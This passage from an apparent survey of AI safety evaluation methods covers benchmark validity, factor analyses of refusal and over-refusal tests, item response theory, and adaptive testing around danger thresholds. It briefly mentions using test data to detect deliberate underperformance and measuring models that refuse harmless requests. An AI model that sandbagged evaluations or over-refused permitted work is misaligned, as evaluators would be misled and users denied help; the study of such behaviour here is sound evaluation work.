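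In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covers more kinds of safety test. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they sorted into four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. They used two ideas from social science, convergent validity (tests of the same concept agree with one another) and discriminant validity (they agree less with tests of other concepts). They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

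The capability benchmarks meant to measure the same ability correlated with each other, but they mostly failed to distinguish one ability from another. A reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. Two safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property, such as refusal or bias, frequently had a correlation around zero or below.

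Desai and colleagues put WMDP in a group called "unsafe behavior", alongside questions about sycophancy and other tendencies that could make advanced AI risky, so the group mixes hazardous knowledge with disposition. Its scores still followed general capability closely. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared two statistical models, one with a single shared ability and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored each model's predictions of held-out answers on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Using separate abilities raised the score by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks, by 0.016 for pairs of one "unsafe behavior" benchmark and one capability benchmark, and by 0.062 for pairs of one refusal test and one test of over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests.

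A test's format may affect which other tests it correlates with more than its subject does. When Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format, format had about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-response refusal tests. Similarly, multiple-choice biology and cyber questions may correlate partly because both are multiple-choice, and scores on a biology question set may poorly predict performance on an agentic biology task. Desai and colleagues could not check the prediction of agentic performance because they left out all multi-turn tasks to save computing costs.

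### The structure of refusal tests

The largest factor analysis of safety benchmarks so far is mostly about models' dispositions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark from which items it passed, where passing usually meant refusing a harmful request. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item they kept. They also used the data to build short tests and detect deliberate underperformance.

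One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Zhu's first component alone explained 79% on general benchmarks. The two studies used different methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the main factor refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The negative correlations make sense because a model that refused everything would get top scores on the first two and fail the third.

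A negative correlation predicts a test's scores as well as a positive one of the same size, because the unexplained share of the variance depends on the square of the correlation. At −0.77, that share is 41%. But the sign matters when a tester averages scores. The three correlations among these benchmarks average −0.18 as they stand and 0.78 after reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so a plain average of the three scores would cancel much of what they have in common.

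The second factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third combines AdvBench, also a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a test about health. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this third factor contextual harm, but its two benchmarks are also the only ones of the eight scored by searching the answers for set phrases. Given what Desai and colleagues found about format, the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

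The number of factors is uncertain. One version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two, and an analysis of the individual items gave similarly mixed results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider "at least two" the robust conclusion. They describe their factor names as summaries of the pattern, and nobody has yet validated the factors as real attributes.

Even one refusal benchmark can contain several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests on a public safety leaderboard with 81 models. On three of the sets, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth was HarmBench. There, a statistical model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out answers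 with an error of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best one-dimensional model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give each model a single HarmBench ability, which hides these differences.

HarmBench's score depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests, including requests about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. A model that gives useless instructions may get the same score as one whose instructions would work, so the score doesn't measure dangerous capability. The correlation of 0.89 is a good reason to drop either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench from a suite of refusal tests, but not to drop a test of weapons knowledge or exploit building.

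### Knowledge, defense and severity in the same models

Comparing capability with disposition requires measuring both on the same models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, did this for twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They measured three things:

- Knowledge is ability on 3,773 multiple-choice questions.
- Defense is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model resists an AI attacker in 298 conversations of five rounds each.
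- Severity is a score from 0 to 100 for how usable the dangerous content is when the model complies with an open-ended request.

Knowledge is a capability, while defense is mainly a disposition. Severity is closer to a capability because it excludes requests the model refuses.

| Pair | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defense | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
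| Defense and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the three are "non-redundant rather than independent". The caution about independence is right, because twelve models are far too few to establish it. The uncertainty of a correlation $r$ from $n$ models is easiest to see on a transformed scale:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

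With twelve models, the standard error is 1/3. If the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.57 to 0.57, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Narrowing that interval to between −0.2 and 0.2 would take nearly a hundred models that are unrelated to one another, and Jin and colleagues' twelve come from only four families. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study with twelve models would find no significant correlation about six times in ten.

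The claim that the measures are not redundant has better support. Even at the upper ends of the intervals, a straight-line prediction would leave 23% to 39% of the variance unexplained. But some of that is probably measurement error, especially for severity. The models' average severity scores all lie between 69 and 78. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other AI judges did on average, while the gap for other families was 1.4 to 2.6 points. A bias of this size could easily reorder models this close together, and it would distort the study's only correlation between two measures of capability.

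Much of the difference in defense scores between Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 may come from software outside the model rather than from different dispositions. The two models had almost identical knowledge, but their defense scores were 89.9 and 60.2. Claude Opus 4 returned an empty reply in 68% of turns, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter run by the provider, and they counted an empty reply as a successful defense. In the 76 conversations without empty replies, Claude Opus 4 scored 69.4, so the gap fell from about 30 points to 9. This comparison is rough because those conversations may have been the milder ones.

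The direction of the relationship also varies between studies. In Jin and colleagues' data, models with more knowledge tended to have better defenses. Ren and colleagues found the opposite for jailbreaks in 2024, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the most capable models often had lower safety scores in biology. The tests and models differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that the link between capability and refusal depends on how developers train and filter their models, so it may not hold for the next model tested.

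Only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern a specific hazard, and most of the rest cover ordinary science. The ranking of models on the 304 had a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking on the full set. Hazardous knowledge therefore followed scientific knowledge closely, as in Ren and colleagues' study. Most of the 304 are about chemistry, so the result is weaker evidence about which biology questions a suite needs.

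### The gap in data on agentic evaluations

Published correlations among biological, cyber and autonomy evaluations of frontier models are hard to find, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models separately in all three areas in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, while scores for autonomy and cyber varied much more. Huang and colleagues think this is because the weapons tests depend mostly on knowledge that is widespread in training data, whereas the other two need planning and reliable execution. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, had hazardous knowledge similar to that of the other models but was much worse at autonomy and cyber tasks.

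A tester who predicted Qwen3-14B's cyber skill from its weapons knowledge would have overestimated it. But the gap could reflect a difference between knowledge and execution rather than between biology and cyber. Performance on an agentic biology task, such as the AAV task, might track cyber skill more closely than it tracks scores on a biology question set. Testing this would require running question sets and agentic tasks in both domains on the same models.

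One obstacle to determining whether tests share an underlying ability is the small number of models in each comparison. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares its model with three others on biology tests. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically one time in 24. Combining successive releases from one developer helps little when they are as similar as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

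Differences in elicitation make it hard to combine results from different developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores on the AAV task could be treated as results from the same test only if both had given their models the same number of attempts, tokens and hours. Elicitation can also change within a single company. If a developer improves its tools for cyber tasks between releases, cyber scores will rise relative to biology scores even if the models' abilities have not changed.

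A saturated test also cannot show whether the ability it measures predicts anything else, because models' scores on it barely differ. In a small cyber pilot by Jin and colleagues, all three models scored at least 98.7% on the knowledge questions, while their defense scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

Developers also tend to publish overall scores without the results for each item. Some secrecy is reasonable because the questions and answers may be dangerous, but a table of passes and failures reveals much less than the questions. Jin and colleagues publish item-level scores and restrict access to the hazardous prompts and answers. If developers did the same for their agentic evaluations and recorded the elicitation method used for each row, outsiders could start estimating the missing correlations.

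### When correlated tests support different decisions

Even a high correlation between two tests would not be enough to justify replacing one with the other. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a multiple-choice biology test and, in a human uplift trial, raise novices' success rate on a laboratory task by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points. The correlation is perfect. A year later, people have become better at working with AI, and the same models raise the success rate by 12, 14 and 16 points. The correlation is still perfect and the test scores have not changed, but if the developer's limit is 10 points, all three models have gone from acceptable to unacceptable.

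This can happen because a correlation only describes how models differ from one another. Adding the same amount to every model's uplift leaves the correlation unchanged. A decision about a threshold depends on the actual amount of uplift, which only the trial measures, because it has a comparison group without the model.

In practice the correlation would also be imperfect. Suppose it is 0.9 and uplift varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. Predictions of uplift from the question score then have a typical error of 4.4 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a new model with a predicted uplift of 8 points has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit of 10.

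The question set can still help decide whether further testing is necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that works this way. The framework's threshold is a model that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon. The developer starts with public benchmarks, including WMDP's biology questions, then runs in-depth tests that compare the model's answers about weapons development with experts' answers.

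Such a screen saves money only when a model does badly on it. A low score is some evidence that the model lacks knowledge a novice would need, though the model might still help by finding information online or troubleshooting an experiment. After a high score, evaluators would still need to test whether novices could use the knowledge. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 already beat human experts on virology questions, and for models like these the screen would nearly always lead to the more expensive tests.

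## How much a single test question tells, and how adaptive testing uses it

Besides dropping whole tests, a developer can save money by asking fewer questions within each test. The methods for doing this come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. These models use the test-taker's ability and the question's properties to predict the chance of a correct answer. Most of the evidence on using these methods with AI models comes from refusal tests, knowledge tests and general benchmarks, with a few studies of agentic tasks.

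### The information in one item

For items that a model either passes or fails, the most common choice is the two-parameter model:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance that an AI model with ability $\theta$ passes the item. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model passes half the time, and the discrimination $a$ is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If $b = 0$ and $a = 2$, raising ability from −1 to 1 raises the chance of passing from 12% to 88%. If $a = 0.5$, the chance rises only from 38% to 62%. Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually set the average ability of past models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

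Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

The product $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is one half, so an item is most informative when the tester is least able to guess the result. Discrimination enters as a square, so doubling it quadruples the information. Three made-up items show both effects:

| Item | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 3 |
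|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| a = 2, b = 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The item with $b = 3$ gives almost no information about a weak model at $\theta = 0$, which fails it 99.8% of the time. It gives a hundred times as much information about a strong model at $\theta = 3$, which passes it half the time.

If the answers to different items are independent once ability is known, their information adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is then

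$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{total information}}}$$

A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 11.1. If their difficulty is well matched to the model, 12 items with $a = 2$ are enough, but 178 are needed with $a = 0.5$. Short tests are possible because items differ this much, and because a long benchmark includes many questions that are far too easy or too hard for each model.

### Calibration on past models

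The tester needs to know $a$ and $b$ before choosing any items. Estimating them is called calibration, and it starts from a score matrix that records which past models passed which items. Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable.

Human exams provide plenty of data for calibrating questions. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,815 medical questions that exam designers had calibrated on more than 40,000 students. Studies that calibrate questions on AI models have far fewer test-takers. One study of general benchmarks had over 3,000 models, but the largest study of safety benchmarks had 192, and comparisons of frontier models on hazard tests often include a dozen or fewer.

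With so few models, the estimates become unstable. If twenty models take an item, and the ten strongest pass while the ten weakest fail, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of $a$ grows without limit. If every model fails an item, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. In a benchmark with thousands of items, some will split a small group of models perfectly by luck, and a selection rule based on $a^2$ will favour them.

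Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on their refusal benchmarks by randomly splitting their models into two halves and calibrating the items on each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. The researchers then added regularization, which penalizes extreme estimates unless the data strongly support them. They used a log-normal prior distribution for discrimination and a normal one for a quantity that combines difficulty and discrimination. With these priors, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

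Squaring these figures gives a rough idea of their effect on a short test. The best-looking AdvBench items would provide about 8% of the information that the calibration predicted without regularization, and about 46% with it. Even with regularization, a tester who trusted the predicted figure would stop too early and report too small a standard error.

With only a dozen models, selecting items by information may be no better than drawing them at random. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed 12 models on 29,309 items from eleven general benchmarks. A set of 1,000 items chosen for high Fisher information reproduced the full ranking of the models less well than 1,000 random items did (a Kendall's τ of 0.69 against 0.89). Allowing for uncertainty in each item's difficulty raised the 0.69 to 0.87, still no better than random. Mandujano Reyes thinks the comparison favours random selection,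 because the target ranking came from the same fitted statistical model that scored the subsets.

The study also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differed in ability with more than 95% confidence, which is surprisingly few for a test of this length. Part of the uncertainty may come from the approximate method, so the result is weak evidence that the models were so hard to tell apart.

Calibrating the questions on people would avoid the shortage of models. Zheng and colleagues' approach assumes that the questions that best separate medical students also separate AI models, which seems plausible for a knowledge exam. For a test of exploit building or pathogen design, the developer would first have to find hundreds of qualified people and let them attempt hazardous tasks.

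### Fixed short tests

The simplest use of calibration is to choose one short list of items and give it to every model. One way to choose the list is to add up each item's information over all the calibration models and take the items with the highest totals. This works badly when many of the models have similar abilities, because the chosen items can all suit that group and measure the other models poorly.

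A better rule adds items one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Once the test measures one group of models well, another item for that group reduces the sum very little, so the rule chooses items that measure other groups. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared the two rules on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues. With 51 items, the one-at-a-time rule produced a ranking of models that had a correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.68 for the highest-total rule, below the 0.78 for random items.

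Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of the three factors they had found in their eight safety benchmarks. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. The three tests total 75 items, less than 2% of the suite.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
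| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items did better in every case, but for contextual harm the difference was negligible. Most of the saving came from shortening the test. Even 25 random items ranked the models fairly well on two of the three factors.

tinyBenchmarks (2024) cut general benchmarks to fixed sets of about 100 items each by grouping similar items and keeping a representative of each group. metabench (2025) selected items by how informative they were and kept an average of about 143 per benchmark. Both give weak and strong models the same questions, which is wasteful if the models are far apart in ability.

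### The adaptive loop

Adaptive testing chooses each new item based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) developed the version that most later work on AI models follows. The test starts with an estimate of the AI model's ability, usually 0. The software picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate, gives it to the model, and updates the estimate from the answer. It repeats these steps until it has used a set number of items or the estimate's standard error is small enough.

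In a made-up test, the tester starts by assuming that the new model resembles past ones, so the estimate is 0 with a standard error of 1. The model passes the first item, which has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so the estimate rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls to 0.75. The software then picks a harder item, with $b = 0.5$. The model fails it, so the estimate drops to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take at least eleven such items in total.

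The starting assumption pulls the estimate towards the average of past models, and this matters more in a short test than in a long one. If the items contribute 10 units of information and the starting assumption contributes 1, the estimate moves about one eleventh of the way towards that average. With an average of 0, a model whose true ability was 3 would come out at around 2.7. This error makes an unusually capable model look safer than it is, so a tester looking for hazards should start from a wider range of possible abilities.

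The raw score on an adaptive test means little, since the software keeps choosing items that the model has about an even chance of passing. A strong and a weak model may both pass half of their items. To recover a score on the full benchmark of $N$ items, the tester combines the observed results with the predicted chances for the items the model never saw:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{asked}} y_j + \sum_{\text{not asked}} P_j(\hat\theta)\right)$$

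where $y_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. After a short test nearly all of this total is prediction, so it is only as good as the calibration.

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six general benchmarks on 102 models, then followed six other models through their training. They compared their adaptive method with metabench, using the same number of questions. The two methods predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark about equally well, but the adaptive scores fluctuated only about a third as much from one training checkpoint to the next. Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, averaged 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

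Stopping at a chosen standard error measures every model with similar precision, but the length of the test varies. In one of Hofmann and colleagues' training runs, the number of items needed varied from about 20 to more than 80. Zheng and colleagues stopped at a standard error of 0.3 and needed 1.3% of their medical questions, or about 37. The resulting estimates for 38 AI models correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the whole set.

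In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated five general benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-item test of common sense, their adaptive test used 41 items on average and estimated ability with an error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The advantage was smaller when they converted ability back into the percentage of correct answers. On TruthfulQA, 100 random items estimated that percentage slightly more accurately than 48 adaptive ones.

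Li and colleagues warn that a reduced test may overemphasise narrow skills unless the designer also controls which topics it covers. The basic selection rule ignores topics, so for a biology test it could select twenty informative questions about laboratory technique and none about making a virus more transmissible. A tester can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of questions from each topic, though this makes the test longer.

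### Testing around a danger threshold

The adaptive loop is designed to measure every model's ability precisely. A threshold decision requires less precision, since the tester only has to know which side of the threshold a model is on. If a model is clearly far below the threshold, measuring exactly how far wastes test items.

Suppose the danger threshold is at $\theta = 2$, and the tester has many items with $a = 2$ and $b = 2$. The tester is deciding whether the model's ability is 2.5 or 1.5. A model at 2.5 passes such an item 73% of the time, and a model at 1.5 passes it 27% of the time. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher ability by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The tester starts from even odds and stops when the odds reach 20 to 1 in either direction. Since $2.7^3$ is about 20, this happens when the numbers of passes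 and failures differ by three.

| True ability | Average number of items before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 9 |

Stopping at a standard error of 0.3 would take at least eleven items of this quality for each of these models. Testing around the threshold concentrates on the models close to it, where a mistake is most likely.

The tester can also set different odds for clearing a model and for raising an alarm. At odds of 20 to 1, the test would wrongly clear about 5% of models whose ability is 2.5. A tester who worries more about missed hazards than false alarms could require odds of 400 to 1 before clearing a model. The model would then have to fail six more questions than it passes, instead of three, and the rule for raising an alarm would stay the same.

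Most of the saving comes from when the tester stops rather than which items the tester picks. For a model at $\theta = 0$, items with $b = 0$ would rule out a dangerous ability about as quickly as items with $b = 2$, because a highly capable model would almost never fail an easy item. But with easy items, the verdict depends heavily on single failures. One failure on an easy item divides the odds of a dangerous ability by seven, and a refusal or a formatting mistake could cause it. A failure on an item at the threshold divides the odds by only 2.7. Passing items at the threshold is also direct evidence that the model can do tasks at the level that worries the developer.

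To use this method, the developer must place the threshold on the ability scale. If the threshold is a benchmark score, such as 0.80, it corresponds to the ability at which the predicted chances of passing average 0.80 over all the items. If it is a description, such as significantly helping people with basic training to make a weapon, someone has to judge which items represent that level. The benchmark must also contain enough items near the threshold, and calibration cannot determine how hard an item is if no past model has passed it.

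Licensing exams are a precedent. The US nursing exam, for example, normally stops once there is 95% confidence that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. Studies of AI models have mostly judged short tests by how well they recover scores and rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) acknowledges that these measures do not directly show whether a short test would lead to the same release decisions as the full test, and recommends counting missed problems and false alarms at the thresholds developers use.

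### Results on refusal and knowledge tests

Spagliardi and colleagues ran the adaptive method on six safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they held out ten models at random, calibrated on the rest, and measured how well the short test reproduced the ranking of the ten. They repeated this 70 to 100 times. Only WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, measures a dangerous capability. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random items did.

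| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

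The AIR-Bench result concerns only the ranking of models. The benchmark covers 314 categories of risk, so six items leave at least 308 of them untested. A model that complied with requests in one untested category and refused all others could keep its place in the ranking.

A correlation of 0.90 is a loose standard even for ranking models. If the most dangerous of ten models drops to fourth place and the others keep their order, the correlation is still 0.93.

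On WMDP-Bio, the adaptive test used 6% of the items, but 78 random items did nearly as well, and random selection fully matched the adaptive test somewhere above 234 items. The adaptive test also saves little money. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run both WMDP-Bio and SafetyBench in full on 29 models. If every item cost the same, a full run of WMDP-Bio cost about 35 cents per model, and the adaptive test would have saved 32 cents of that.

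Adaptive selection can do worse than random selection, as it did on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behaviour. It was ahead with 19 items (about 0.71 against 0.46), but random selection reached 0.90 with roughly 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between a benchmark's items, since adaptive selection gains little when all items discriminate about equally well. Yet SafetyBench had the second-highest variation of the six benchmarks. Adaptive selection possibly failed there because only 19 models were available to calibrate 11,435 items, so many of the items that looked best may have done so by chance. WMDP-Bio had equally few calibration models, which might be why its gain was so small.

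Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had more models and stronger regularization, did find a gain on HarmBench. About ten adaptive items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94. All three benchmarks test refusal, so the result provides little evidence about capability tests.

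The advantage faded quickly as the tests got longer. At 25 items, the adaptive test's error on those three benchmarks was only 4% to 21% lower, and by 50 items random selection recovered scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over the whole suite, adaptive selection stayed ahead for longer. Its error with 25 items was 22% lower than that of random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it. Beyond 100 items the two were practically equal. The fixed test beat random selection between 10 and 50 items and then fell behind.

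Random selection catches up for two reasons. First, a benchmark may contain only a few highly discriminating items, as Spagliardi and colleagues explain for AIR-Bench. The adaptive method uses them first, while a growing random sample gradually picks them up by chance. Second, random sampling has no lasting bias, so its error keeps shrinking as the test gets longer, whereas errors in the adaptive method's calibration do not shrink with more questions. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful when the tester can run only ten to fifty items.

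### Agentic tasks

Many agentic evaluations also have ten to fifty items, and they are much more expensive than question sets. ExploitBench has 41 tasks and the DNA screening test has ten. Researchers have begun applying IRT to agentic tasks, but apparently nobody has published an adaptive version of a long dangerous capability evaluation. Spagliardi and colleagues leave agentic tests to future work.

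The study closest in subject is *CWE-bench* (2026), in which eleven AI agents each attempted 250 software security tasks four times. The researchers fitted a one-parameter model, which gives every task the same discrimination, and used it to analyse the results, not to choose tasks. They estimated that 66 of the tasks were too hard for even the strongest agent to solve half the time, with a 95% interval from 48 to 78. The interval is wide because eleven agents provide little data for calibration. A tester using a one-parameter model can match tasks to an agent's ability but cannot tell which tasks separate agents most sharply, and so loses much of the advantage of adaptive selection.

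In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) chose agentic tasks adaptively from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which one full run costs $350 to $500 on average. They tested 30 combinations of a language model and a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). Before running any tasks, they predicted each combination's ability from how the same model had done with other scaffolds and how the same scaffold had done with other models. This prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. By roughly 40 tasks, all the methods had converged.

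Those numbers are less encouraging for a hazard test. The prediction requires earlier results for the same language model, which a developer doesn't have when testing a new one. Also, 40 tasks is a small part of SWE-bench Verified but almost all of ExploitBench, so running only 40 would save little testing there.

She and Lin studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data, using a benchmark of 519 multi-step questions. They calibrated the methods on 287 runs of the agent and tested them on 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

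| Questions asked | Random | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |

With 20 or 50 questions, where the saving would be largest, the adaptive test using a one-parameter model did worse than random selection. A version that allowed for several abilities did better than random selection at every length and had an error of 1.97 points with 100 questions. But Hofmann and colleagues had found that models that allowed for several abilities gave worse results on general benchmarks. A developer would also rarely have as much data for a hazard test as She and Lin, who had hundreds of runs of one evolving agent to learn from.

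Meta's team nevertheless deployed the fixed tests. To build one, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. Every run contains the same questions, so developers can see which ones changed from pass to fail. The questions can also run at the same time.

An adaptive test has to wait for each result before it can choose the next task, and this delay matters more when tasks are long. If ten tasks take up to 24 hours each, a fixed test can run them all at once and finish in a day, whereas an adaptive test might take ten days. A tester could compromise by running a small batch of tasks, updating the estimate, and then choosing the next batch.

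If attempts at a task are independent, $n$ attempts provide $n$ times the information of one. But if a model either can exploit a particular flaw every time or can't exploit it at all, ten attempts will give the same result ten times and provide little more information than one. Real tasks probably fall between these two cases, so treating attempts as independent makes the standard error too small. For a benchmark with several attempts per task, Ge and colleagues counted a task as passed if at least half of the attempts succeeded, and checked that treating the attempts as separate trials led to similar conclusions. Their pass rule gives a model that succeeds once in five attempts the same score as one that never succeeds.

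Many hazard tests also give partial credit, as Anthropic's long virology tasks do. The two-parameter model handles only passes and failures. Extensions for graded scores exist, but they require estimating more parameters from the same few AI models.

Researchers are also trying to calibrate tasks without running agents on them. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Ge and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulties from past results, then trains a predictor to reproduce them from the task description, the code, the tests and the reference solution. The best method scored 0.70 (0.5 is guessing) at telling successes from failures on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark left out of its training. A model calibrated on real results from that benchmark scored 0.91. Predictions this rough could help a designer spread new tasks over a range of difficulty, but they would be a weak basis for deciding whether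 a model has crossed a danger threshold.

Another way to save money is to stop individual runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from an agent's behaviour partway through a task whether it will succeed, and ends the run once the outcome seems clear. The resulting ranking of 16 agents correlated at 0.991 with the ranking from full runs. Stopping early suits long hazard tasks better than adaptive selection does, because it keeps every task and lets them run in parallel. However, the predictor may end a run that looks hopeless but would have succeeded. A developer could estimate how often that happens by letting a random sample of the runs it predicts will fail continue to the end.

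## Choosing whole benchmarks by information or by coverage

A developer that shortens every test still has to set each one up, and some evaluations, such as human uplift trials, have little that can be cut. Running only some of the tests and predicting the results of the others could save more. This requires a table of past models' scores on the tests, the correlation between each pair of tests, and a rule for choosing tests from those correlations. The evidence on such rules comes almost entirely from general benchmarks.

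### Four selection rules

Let $S$ be the set of chosen tests and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$. Let $E_j(S)$ be the share of test $j$'s variance that a linear regression on the chosen tests explains. This share is 1 if $j$ is in $S$, and $r_{ij}^2$ if $S$ contains only test $i$.

Two of the rules measure information. They come from research on sensor placement, where engineers want a few sensors to reveal as much as possible about conditions over a whole area. The first is entropy, which measures how uncertain the chosen scores are as a group before anyone runs the tests:

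$$F_{\text{entropy}}(S) = \log \det R_S$$

Here $R_S$ is the correlation matrix of the chosen tests. For two tests with correlation $r$, its determinant is $1 - r^2$, which is 1 when $r = 0$ and 0.0975 when $r = 0.95$. Maximising entropy therefore favours tests that are weakly correlated with each other.

The second is mutual information, which measures how much the chosen scores reveal about the scores of the remaining tests $T$:

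$$F_{\text{MI}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{\det R_S \, \det R_T}{\det R}$$

The other two rules measure coverage, meaning how well the chosen tests predict every test in the suite. Explained variance adds up the explained shares:

$$F_{\text{EV}}(S) = \sum_j E_j(S)$$

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, shows that this rule follows directly from the goal of predicting scores with a small squared error. If the correlations are exact and the developer runs $k$ of $N$ tests, the predictions explain this share of the variance in the other scores:

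$$R^2 = \frac{F_{\text{EV}}(S) - k}{N - k}$$

The $k$ is subtracted because each chosen test explains all of its own variance. The information rules aren't linked to prediction error in this way. They use logarithms, so reducing a test's unexplained variance from 2% to 1% counts as much as reducing it from 80% to 40%, even though the second reduction lowers the squared error forty times as much.

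Facility location is a simpler coverage rule, which gives each test credit only for its best single substitute among the chosen tests:

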